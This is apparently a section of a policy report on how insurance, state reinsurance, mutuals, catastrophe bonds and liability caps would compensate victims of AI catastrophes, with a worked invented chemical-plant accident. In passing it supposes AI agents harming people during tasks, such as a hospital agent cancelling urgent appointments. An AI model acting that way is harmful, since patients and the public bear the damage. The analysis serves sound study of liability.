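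Most of the money for victims would therefore have to come from the developer. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, more than 2,600 times Munich Re's limit. If a general cap limited Anthropic's liability to $1 billion, victims would lose access to nearly all of this money, and no insurer would replace it. Even without a cap, victims could not count on it, because Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing.

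Operators have a different problem, because insurers are preparing to withdraw cover that many businesses assume they have. According to the insurance broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning the policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. Berkley's draft would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

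By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS. Insurers have retreated less so far than these numbers suggest, because a filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

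Insurance exclusions matter to victims because the operator is often the easiest party to sue. Suppose a hospital's AI agent cancels urgent appointments and patients die. If the hospital's policy excludes claims "arising out of" AI, the families have to collect from the hospital's own funds or win a harder case against the developer. New AI policies might not fill the gap, because some cover only a model the buyer has declared in advance and others exclude "black-box" systems the buyer cannot explain, which could describe every frontier model.

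### What insurers could pay and what they offer

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, at least 200 times Munich Re's limit, would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. But Trout, the report's lead author, suggests in his own paper on regulation by insurance that insurers may not offer coverage much above $500 million. The two figures are compatible if the first is what all insurers could pay across many policies and the second is what they would sell to one developer.

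The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 cost insurers about $40 billion. That loss was spread across many insurers, which had each sold thousands of small policies and passed part of the risk to reinsurers around the world. Covering one AI developer for $10 billion would instead require dozens of insurers to share a single policy, and none of them knows how to estimate the risk.

Insurers would also need capital to back the cover. Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion of cover against an accident with a yearly probability of 0.2%. Expected claims are only $2 million a year, but the insurer must always have access to $1 billion. If its investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium must be about $82 million, 41 times the expected claims. Insurers normally reduce this cost by using the same capital to back several unrelated risks, since a Florida hurricane and a Japanese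 earthquake rarely happen in the same year.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they pool their incident data, agree on safety standards and model disasters together. This is plausible for the businesses that use AI, but the forecast comes partly from people who would profit from it. One contributor, Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and several others work for insurers and brokers.

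### Why the largest losses are so hard to insure

Insurance works best when clients have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 1,000 businesses that use AI agents, and each business has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the accidents are unrelated, $200 million is enough to pay every claim in more than 99% of years.

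If instead all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that harms all of them at once, the expected cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it needs 50 times as much in reserve.

Three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a failure in one model could cause losses at many companies at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that the failure of a shared model was the clearest new problem for insurers. According to AI Central, an Aon executive has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not the same mistake at thousands of companies.

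One insurer can also face the losses under several kinds of policy. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across lines of insurance. For example, an attack by a rogue agent might lead to claims under a client's cyber, property and directors' liability policies.

A disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could reduce the value of the shares that insurers would sell to pay claims, which a hurricane doesn't usually do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on America's leading share index since ChatGPT's launch.

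Insurers also lack a record of past losses. Even a good record would soon be out of date, since the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government make insurers estimate what they would owe in hypothetical AI disasters, as it has long done for terrorist attacks. One scenario might be hackers using a model to close 20 ports for a week. The exercise could start immediately and would show which insurers had taken on too much of the same risk. It would not show how likely the attack is, which insurers also need to know to set a fair premium.

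### Making developers buy cover

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications and larger punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophic risks. An insurance requirement works only if someone sells the cover. If a law required $10 billion of cover today, no developer could buy a policy that met the requirement.

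Trout favours a narrow insurance requirement that forces a few major developers to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He warns against a broad requirement, which developers could satisfy with small policies for routine accidents. To help a specialised insurer grow, he would stop developers from using a "pure captive", an insurer that one business owns and uses only to insure itself. With a captive, the money stays in the same corporate group and no outsider has a reason to check the developer's safety.

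The richest developers could fill some of the gap with cash. A law might require $10 billion of financial security, made up of whatever insurance is available at a reasonable price and money in a trust that only accident victims can claim. The developer couldn't spend the trust money on computing, and would still lose its own money in an accident. But no insurer would inspect the part that the trust covered, so the developer might need outside safety audits as well.

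Insurers' conditions can discourage honest reporting as well as carelessness. David Sacks suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's executives for personal liability because of a safety problem reported internally under the White House's voluntary accord. This would give executives a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to want it unreported. It would be safer to deny cover only when executives ignored or concealed the report.

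### A mutual owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. The companies would own it and insure each other, so each would have money at stake in the others' safety. Dattani, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects the mutual to enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research.

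*Underwriting the Agent Economy* offers Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by American nuclear operators, as a model for an AI mutual. The company mostly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns. An AI mutual that paid for harm to the public would take on a much less predictable risk.

Suppose five developers each put $100 million a year into a mutual. It would take 40 years to collect $20 billion, ignoring interest. The members could instead promise to pay up to $4 billion each after an accident, but the developer that caused it might be bankrupt. That would leave $16 billion from the other four, who would have to raise the money just when investors were abandoning AI companies. It seems better to combine the two, with a prepaid fund for the first few billion dollars and promises backed by bank letters of credit above that.

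Membership in a mutual would probably have to be compulsory. Careful developers would not want to share losses with a reckless one, so a voluntary mutual might exclude the company whose victims would most need it. Because the members would be competitors, they would need permission under competition law to agree on safety standards, and independent inspectors who could examine a model without revealing its details to other members.

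### Catastrophe bonds

An insurer can also transfer part of its risk to investors by issuing a catastrophe bond. A separate company holds the investors' money in safe assets, and the investors receive interest and a share of the insurer's premiums. If a defined catastrophe happens before the bond matures, the insurer uses the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

Catastrophe bonds have a great advantage for victims because the money is set aside in advance. This also makes the bonds expensive, since $1 billion of cover ties up $1 billion. Investors hold more than $50 billion of these bonds, mostly for storms and earthquakes, but the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

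AI bonds would need a trigger that both sides could check. A hurricane bond can pay when the wind reaches a certain speed at a certain place. A bond that paid when "an AI model causes 100 deaths" could lead to years of argument about causation. A 24-hour outage of a leading model would be easy to verify, but a bond with that trigger would pay nothing if the model kept running while it helped someone make a pathogen. A bond could instead pay according to the insurer's actual claims, but investors would then have to wait for the courts.

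Some researchers hope that the price of such bonds would show how large investors think the risk is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* casts doubt on this, because developers know much more about their models than investors do. Investors would either demand a very high return or pay for the kind of technical assessment an insurer needs. They might also find AI bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds, which appeal partly because storms have little effect on share prices.

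### Three American schemes for sharing losses with the state

Even with all these layers, private money might cover only the first $10 billion or $20 billion of a disaster. The US government already shares losses from rocket launches, terrorist attacks and vaccine injuries, in different ways:

| | Commercial space launch | Terrorism insurance | Childhood and other routine vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
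| Who pays first | The launch company's insurer, up to $500 million at most | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the relevant lines | A public fund |
| What the state pays | The next $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today, if Congress provides the money | 80% of each insurer's further losses, once losses across the industry pass $200 million | The whole award, with a limit of $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death |
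| Who pays above that | The launch company | Nobody, once total losses reach $100 billion in a year | The state sets no limit on medical costs |
| Who pays for the state's promise | Taxpayers | Taxpayers first, then businesses that buy insurance | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax of 75 cents per disease in each dose |
| End date | The 2015 renewal covered licence applications complete by 30 September 2025; later ones depend on further renewals | 31 December 2027, unless Congress renews it | None |

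The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the "maximum probable loss" for each space launch, and the company must carry insurance for that amount or show that it can pay it. For harm to the public, the calculation leaves out losses with a probability below one in ten million. The required amount can't exceed $500 million or the most insurance available worldwide at a reasonable cost, whichever is less.

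Suppose the FAA sets the required insurance at $200 million, and the rocket does $6 billion of damage. The insurer pays $200 million, the government can pay about $4 billion, and the company owes the remaining $1.8 billion. So the company's liability has no cap. However, a precaution that reduced the damage from $4 billion to $1 billion would save the company nothing, because the insurer and the government would cover the damage in either case. The government does not pay if the company caused the accident through wilful misconduct.

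An AI regulator could not calculate a maximum probable loss the way the FAA can, by estimating where debris might fall and how many people live there. At a threshold of one in ten million, the figure for a frontier model might include losses from a pandemic. The rule that limits required insurance to what insurers can reasonably offer would be easier to copy, because the requirement can rise as the market grows.

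The government also has a special reason to share launch losses. A 1972 treaty makes it liable to other countries for damage on the ground from any launch on American territory. It has no such treaty liability for American AI models.

**Terrorism.** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism, so Congress promised in 2002 to share their losses. In return, insurers must offer terrorism cover to their business customers. If an insurer has $1 billion of yearly premiums in the relevant lines and an attack costs it $1.7 billion, it pays the first $200 million (20% of its premiums) and 20% of the remaining $1.5 billion. The insurer therefore pays $500 million in all, and the government pays $1.2 billion.

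Insurers pay no upfront fee for this promise. After a smaller attack, the Treasury must use a surcharge on business insurance policies to recover 140% of what it spent, but after the largest attacks it may choose not to. The Treasury has never had to pay, because it has never certified an act of terrorism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the scheme a "straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it has made people less careful.

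**Vaccines.** Since 1988, most people who believe a routine vaccine injured them have had to apply to a federal programme before they can sue the manufacturer. They do not have to prove fault. If their injury is on an official list and occurred within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it. The programme has paid more than $5 billion, but Congress has never raised the two $250,000 limits it set in 1986.

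A separate programme covers COVID-19 vaccines. Manufacturers are liable only for wilful misconduct, and compensation for victims depends on money from Congress instead of a tax on each dose. By 2025, the programme had paid only a few dozen of roughly 14,000 claims. The manufacturers' protection took effect at once, whether or not victims received compensation. A legislature that gave AI developers a similar shield in exchange for a public fund should make the shield conditional on the fund having money and paying claims on time.

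The vaccine model suits frequent injuries with a known pattern. An annual charge of $1 on each of a billion chatbot users would raise $1 billion a year to compensate people whom chatbots harm. But doctors and courts would first need enough evidence to draw up a list of injuries, and nobody can list the harms of an unprecedented disaster in advance.

### Whether the state should cover AI

The best argument for state cover is that the government would probably pay after an AI catastrophe anyway. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the government cannot credibly promise to let essential industries fail or leave the public without relief. If developers expect a rescue, they already have some of the benefits of state cover without paying for it. A formal scheme would at least let the government charge them and set conditions, such as security rules and access to models for testing. The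 government could also run classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons and give insurers summary scores to use in setting premiums.

State cover might also keep insurance available to businesses that had nothing to do with the disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites estimates that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which the lives and property lost account for only $56 billion. Much of the rest came from fear, and the sudden lack of terrorism insurance also halted construction projects and grounded airlines. If insurers stopped covering AI after a disaster, hospitals and factories might have to switch off systems that were working well. This is a good argument for reinsuring operators' insurers, but a weaker one for protecting the developer.

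FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, made a similar case for federal reinsurance of cyber risk, arguing that it would lower insurers' cost of capital and let them cover more companies. In the earlier example of a $1 billion policy, if the state took the top $900 million, the insurer would need capital for only $100 million, and the premium could fall from $82 million to about $8 million. Taxpayers would then carry nine-tenths of the risk. The state can probably carry it more cheaply than an insurer because it can borrow after a disaster instead of holding capital beforehand, but it would still bear some cost.

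Allen proposes four policy changes that he hopes will make insurance "an accelerator, not a brake, on AI adoption". Businesses and people harmed in ordinary accidents would benefit from clearer and cheaper cover. But insurance could speed up adoption without helping the victims of a catastrophe. If every company in America could buy a $10 million AI policy, adoption might rise sharply while a $30 billion disaster remained mostly uninsured.

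Tran questions whether the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. Vaccinating one child also helps protect others. Some AI systems may have similarly wide benefits, for example by helping to discover medicines, but a promise to cover all frontier models would support advertising tools on the same terms. The objection is weaker against a scheme that developers fully fund.

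### How state cover changes a developer's incentives

The usual objection to state cover is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. How serious it is depends on where the state's share begins and what the developer pays for the cover. The developer from the earlier example, with $20 billion in assets and no liability cap, can spend $60 million a year to halve the 0.2% yearly risk of a $100 billion accident.

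| Design | What victims receive | Developer's yearly gain from the precaution | State's expected net cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state cover | $20 billion | $20 million | Nothing |
| Free cover above $20 billion | $100 billion | $20 million | $160 million |
| Free cover above $1 billion, with no further claim on the developer | $100 billion | $1 million | $198 million |
| Cover above $1 billion, after which the state recovers what it can from the developer | $100 billion | $20 million | $160 million |
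| Cover above $1 billion, for a fee that matches the developer's risk | $100 billion | $100 million | Nothing |

Free cover above $20 billion does not weaken the developer's incentive, because bankruptcy would have spared it those losses anyway. Cover that starts at $1 billion nearly eliminates the incentive if the developer owes nothing above that amount. The state can restore the incentive by paying the victims and then pursuing the developer for the money, so compensating people quickly doesn't require a liability cap. Only the fee makes the precaution worth its $60 million cost to this developer.

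The last row is close to Trout's proposal for compulsory state insurance, as long as each developer's fee reflects its own precautions.

A fair fee would not build up enough money to pay for the disaster. If it took the precaution, this developer would pay $99 million a year, or about $5 billion over 50 years without interest. The state would have to borrow most of the $99 billion it had promised. Trout also wants to spend the fees on safety research rather than save them.

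He would allocate the research money by quadratic financing, a formula in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions it attracts. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets nothing from the fees, while a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets another $12 million from the fees, for a total of $16 million. This rewards research that several developers find useful and that each might otherwise leave to the others. But a few developers could agree to support each other's favourite projects. Spending the fees on research also makes victims depend entirely on the government's willingness to borrow.

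### Who should pay when the promise is free

A government that cannot estimate a fair fee may charge nothing, as it does for launch companies and terrorism insurers. Free cover is more likely to affect the risk from AI than the risk from terrorism, because a developer chooses how to test its model and when to release it, while the owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack it.

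Even a rough fee would be better than none. Officials could start with the experts' lowest credible estimate of an accident's probability and raise the fee for developers that failed an audit. If they put the probability of a $100 billion accident at 0.05% when it was really 0.2%, the developer would pay a quarter of the fair fee. It would still have a reason to take better precautions if doing so lowered the fee.

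The state could also collect the money afterwards. If it copied the terrorism scheme, it would add a surcharge to business insurance, so businesses such as bakeries and garages would help pay for an AI developer's mistake. It would be fairer to charge the developer first and then the other frontier developers. A 2% levy on an industry with $200 billion in yearly revenue would take 20 years to recover $80 billion. Careful developers would object to paying for a rival's accident, but they would have a reason to watch each other, as nuclear operators do.

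Congress would have to write such a levy into law before the accident. Afterwards, the surviving developers could argue they had never agreed to it, and the government might hesitate to tax an industry that had just lost its investors. Congress does not seem close to passing such a law. In the autumn, Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* described the competing AI proposals in Congress as unlikely to advance in the near term.

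## One accident under six liability rules

How much victims recover depends on both the liability rule and how much money the developer has. This section applies each rule to the same invented accident.

An AI system controls the valves at a chemical plant, and its developer runs it under contract. One night the system responds wrongly to a rise in pressure, vents toxic gas over a city and releases waste into a river. The gas kills 120 people and leaves 20,000 with lasting lung damage. Valid claims come to $15 billion:

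- $1.2 billion for the deaths, at $10 million each
- $9.8 billion for the injuries, at an average of $490,000 each
- $4 billion for restoring the river and its wetlands

The developer has $8 billion in assets that victims can reach and $500 million of insurance. The calculations assume that the developer is the only defendant, that a public authority can claim for the river, and that the accident meets the legal definition of a catastrophe. They exclude property damage.

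### What victims recover

| Rule | What victims must prove about the developer's conduct | Developer's liability | Victims recover | Share of claims | Paid from the developer's own assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Negligence | $15 billion | $8.5 billion | 57% | $8 billion |
| General cap of $2 billion | Negligence | $2 billion | $2 billion | 13% | $1.5 billion |
| The same cap, lifted for catastrophes | Negligence | $15 billion | $8.5 billion | 57% | $8 billion |
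| Shield for catastrophes | Recklessness, or negligence and a failed condition | Nothing | Nothing | 0% | Nothing |
| Strict liability, no cap | Nothing | $15 billion | $8.5 billion | 57% | $8 billion |
| Funded cap of $12 billion | Nothing | $12 billion | $12 billion | 80% | $1.15 billion |

(The rows for negligence assume that victims have proved it. "Victims" includes the authority that claims for the river.)

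The shield row assumes that the developer was not reckless and met every condition, such as publishing a safety protocol. If victims could defeat the shield, the developer would owe $15 billion and the victims would recover $8.5 billion.

The funded cap resembles the American nuclear scheme. The insurer pays $500 million, and ten developers, including the one responsible, pay $1.15 billion each:

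$0.5 billion + 10 × $1.15 billion = $12 billion

Victims recover $3.5 billion more than they would with no cap, even though the legal limit is $3 billion below their losses. But the responsible developer spends less of its own money than it would under the $2 billion cap. The fund would therefore do little to improve safety unless contributions reflected each developer's risk.

The fund also has to have the money when victims need it. If three of the ten developers failed to pay, victims would recover $8.55 billion, hardly more than with no cap. If four failed to pay, victims would recover $7.4 billion.

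### When the order changes

Each column below changes one fact about the accident and shows what victims would recover.

| Rule | Original accident | Developer has $80 billion in assets | Claims total $60 billion | Victims cannot prove any fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $8.5 billion | $15 billion | $8.5 billion | Nothing |
| General cap of $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
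| The same cap, lifted for catastrophes | $8.5 billion | $15 billion | $8.5 billion | Nothing |
| Shield for catastrophes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strict liability, no cap | $8.5 billion | $15 billion | $8.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Funded cap of $12 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |

If the developer is rich, victims recover all their losses under unlimited liability but $3 billion less under the funded cap. The two rules pay the same amount when the developer has $11.5 billion in reachable assets. The harm exception, which lifts the $2 billion cap, gives victims another $6.5 billion from the poorer developer and $13 billion from the richer one.

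If claims total $60 billion, the order stays the same, but every rule leaves most of the loss unpaid. The funded cap covers 20% of it, unlimited liability 14% and the general cap 3%. A developer with $80 billion could pay all $60 billion, so the size of a disaster alone is not a reason to prefer a fund.

Lifting a cap does not help victims who cannot prove negligence. If victims have a probability p of proving it, they would recover an average of p × $8.5 billion with no cap. Strict liability with a $2 billion cap would give them more if p were below about 24%. Even if the developer had $80 billion, the funded cap would give them more unless p were above 80%. A legislature choosing between these rules needs to estimate how often victims could prove negligence against an AI developer.

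### Who bears the rest

Victims and the public bear $6.5 billion of losses under unlimited liability, $13 billion under the general cap, $15 billion under the shield and $3 billion under the funded cap. The developer's shareholders also lose everything under unlimited liability, whereas the developer keeps $6.5 billion under the general cap.

Injured people would bear much of the shortfall through lost income and years of care. Health insurers and public programmes would pay some of the medical bills. The authority would have to fund the rest of the river work from taxes or leave it unfinished.

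The bankruptcy of the Californian utility PG&E led to such a shortfall. The Fire Victim Trust, which compensates people harmed by fires between 2015 and 2018, had awarded claimants $19.57 billion and paid $13.72 billion by the end of September 2026. Its final payment, set for 14 October, would bring each person's total to 71.25% of their award.

Taxpayers also lost money. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had claimed $3.9 billion for disaster relief, to be paid from the same money as the victims' compensation. It agreed to cut its claim to $1 billion and to wait until victims had been paid in full, according to the Los Angeles Times article *PG&E strikes deal with FEMA over $3.9 billion in fire claims* (2020). Since the victims were never paid in full, FEMA should have received nothing. Courthouse News reported that the victims' lawyers had argued that federal law lets FEMA recover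 relief costs only from someone who causes a disaster intentionally. If that is right, taxpayers would pay for federal relief after almost any AI accident, whatever the liability rule.

### Injury and environmental claims in bankruptcy

A developer that owed $15 billion and had $8 billion would probably file for bankruptcy. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained the usual order of payment in a 2005 report on polluters. Secured creditors, such as a bank with a claim on the developer's chips, are paid first, then priority creditors, and then general unsecured creditors, who usually share what remains in proportion to their claims.

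The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* gives priority to ten kinds of claims, including the costs of the bankruptcy itself, limited amounts of unpaid wages, and many taxes. Claims for death or injury have priority only if the debtor was operating a vehicle or vessel while intoxicated. Environmental claims have no priority of their own, and the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Chapter 11* confirms that the government's claims have no special priority unless they are for taxes. The injured people and the river authority would therefore normally rank equally with each other and with the developer's bondholders and suppliers.

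Those other creditors could cost victims a lot. Suppose the developer also owes $4 billion to unsecured lenders. The insurance goes to victims, whose remaining $14.5 billion of claims compete with the lenders' $4 billion for the developer's $8 billion:

$0.5 billion + $8 billion × 14.5 ÷ 18.5 ≈ $6.8 billion

Victims would recover 45% of their losses instead of 57%. Recovery under the funded cap would fall much less, because payments from the other developers would not be part of the bankruptcy.

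Clean-up costs sometimes rank higher, especially for land the bankrupt company owns. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon a hazardous waste site in breach of reasonable health and safety laws. The trustee may then have to make the site safe with money that would have gone to creditors.

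Courts disagree about who else can use this route. In *Pennsylvania v. Conroy*, an appeal court ruled that a state's costs of removing hazardous waste counted as administrative expenses, which rank above ordinary claims (Mandelbaum, 1995). But the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Oregon refused that rank to a landlord who had cleaned up contaminated soil, because the work did not benefit the bankrupt company's estate.

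Orders to stop continuing pollution also generally survive bankruptcy, while duties to clean up past pollution that no longer threatens anyone probably do not, according to Morgan Lewis' *What to Know About Environmental Liabilities in Bankruptcy* (2023). A company that defies such an order can create new claims that rank above the old ones. Vaccaro, in *Bankruptcy and Environmental Law Collide in Federal Appeals Court*, describes a fuel distributor that, after filing for bankruptcy, ignored a court order to shut its unsafe tanks. Its $192,000 fine took priority, leaving less for its other creditors.

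Few of these exceptions would help in the invented accident, because the developer owns neither the plant nor the river. GAO found that clean-up costs at property a bankrupt company does not own are typically general unsecured debts, which often receive "pennies on the dollar". In the bankruptcy of the mining company ASARCO, the *ASARCO (AZ) Settlement Agreement* (2009) also gave the public trustees for natural resources in Arizona a general unsecured claim, of about $3.8 million, for restoring nature.

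A low rank matters less if the company has money. ASARCO paid $1.79 billion for clean-up and restoration across the country, and a Justice Department official explained that the company had been profitable while in bankruptcy (Williams, 2009, *Feds Get $1.79 B from ASARCO to Clean Up Mining Sites*).

Creditors can also negotiate a different division. In PG&E's case, governments and insurers received cash, as the American Bankruptcy Institute reported, whereas fire victims received part of their settlement in PG&E shares. After the chemical company Tronox went bankrupt, its creditors pursued Kerr-McGee, part of the oil group Anadarko, for allegedly putting assets beyond their reach. Anadarko paid $5.15 billion plus interest. EPA's *Recovering Costs from Parties in Bankruptcy* puts the environmental share at about $4.475 billion and the share for injured people and other tort claimants at $605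 million. If an AI developer had moved assets to an affiliate before the accident, its victims might similarly recover them.

### Dividing the money between people and the river

Equal ranking in bankruptcy would allocate $6.2 billion of the $8.5 billion to the injured people and bereaved families, and $2.3 billion to the river. A legislature that caps liability can choose a different division. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Priority Rules on Compensation for Nuclear Damage in National Legislations* (2018) lists several divisions that countries have adopted for nuclear accidents. A 1997 international agreement gives priority to deaths and injuries. Slovenia reserves two-thirds of the money for deaths and injuries and one-third for other damage. The Netherlands also reserves two-thirds, but lets people with unpaid injury claims compete for the remaining third.

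| Method of division | $2 billion cap: people | $2 billion cap: river | $12 billion fund: people | $12 billion fund: river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to claims | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $8.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Deaths and injuries first | $2 billion | Nothing | $11 billion | $1 billion |
| Slovenian method | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Dutch method | $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $9.7 billion | $2.3 billion |

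The Slovenian method reserves two-thirds of the money for deaths and injuries, but these make up 73% of the claims here, so people would receive less than under a proportional division. The $12 billion fund would cover the damage to the river in full but leave the death and injury claims $3 billion short. Nobody can predict the mix of harms in an AI accident, so a statute should not fix the shares in advance unless it also lets unpaid injury claims draw on the rest of the fund, as Dutch law does.

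Paying people first is easier to defend, since an injured person may need care immediately and a river may partly recover by itself. But delaying cleanup can let poison spread and hurt more people. A fund could pay for urgent containment first, then deaths and injuries, then longer-term restoration.

The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the court-approved plan for dividing the money after a nuclear accident to provide for personal injury, property damage and injuries that may appear later. It does not mention ecological harm as a separate class, so if an AI statute copied the wording, the river authority could end up arguing over whether the plan covered its claim.

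The strangest division of compensation could come from a shield like the one in Illinois SB 3444, which does not cover ecological harm. If an authority could bring a negligence claim and won, it would recover the full $4 billion for the river, while the families of the 120 people killed would receive nothing.

### What the figures leave out

**Legal costs.** American injury lawyers often take about a third of what they win. With no cap, that fee would reduce the $6.2 billion for people to about $4.2 billion. Rules that do not require proof of fault should cost less to apply, though lawyers would still argue about causation and the value of each injury.

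**Delay.** At a discount rate of 5% a year, $8.5 billion paid six years after an accident is worth $6.3 billion on the day of the accident. A fund could pay sooner, but it would have to hold back money for people who fall ill later. Slovakia reserves half of its nuclear compensation for claims made in the first six months, 30% for claims made by the end of the second year and 20% for claims made by the end of the tenth.

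**Other defendants.** The plant's owner might also be liable. If the owner was negligent and could pay $3 billion, victims would recover $11.5 billion with no cap on the developer, $5 billion with the general cap and $3 billion with the shield. Victims would still recover $12 billion under a funded cap that made the developer the only possible defendant, so the funded cap would lose most of its advantage over unlimited liability.

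**Disputed causation.** Many residents might have had lung disease before the accident. If half of the injury claims by value failed for that reason, the remaining claims would total $10.1 billion. The funded cap would then cover all of them, and a developer with no cap could pay 84% of them. People who were injured but could not prove that the accident caused their injuries would recover nothing under any of the six rules.
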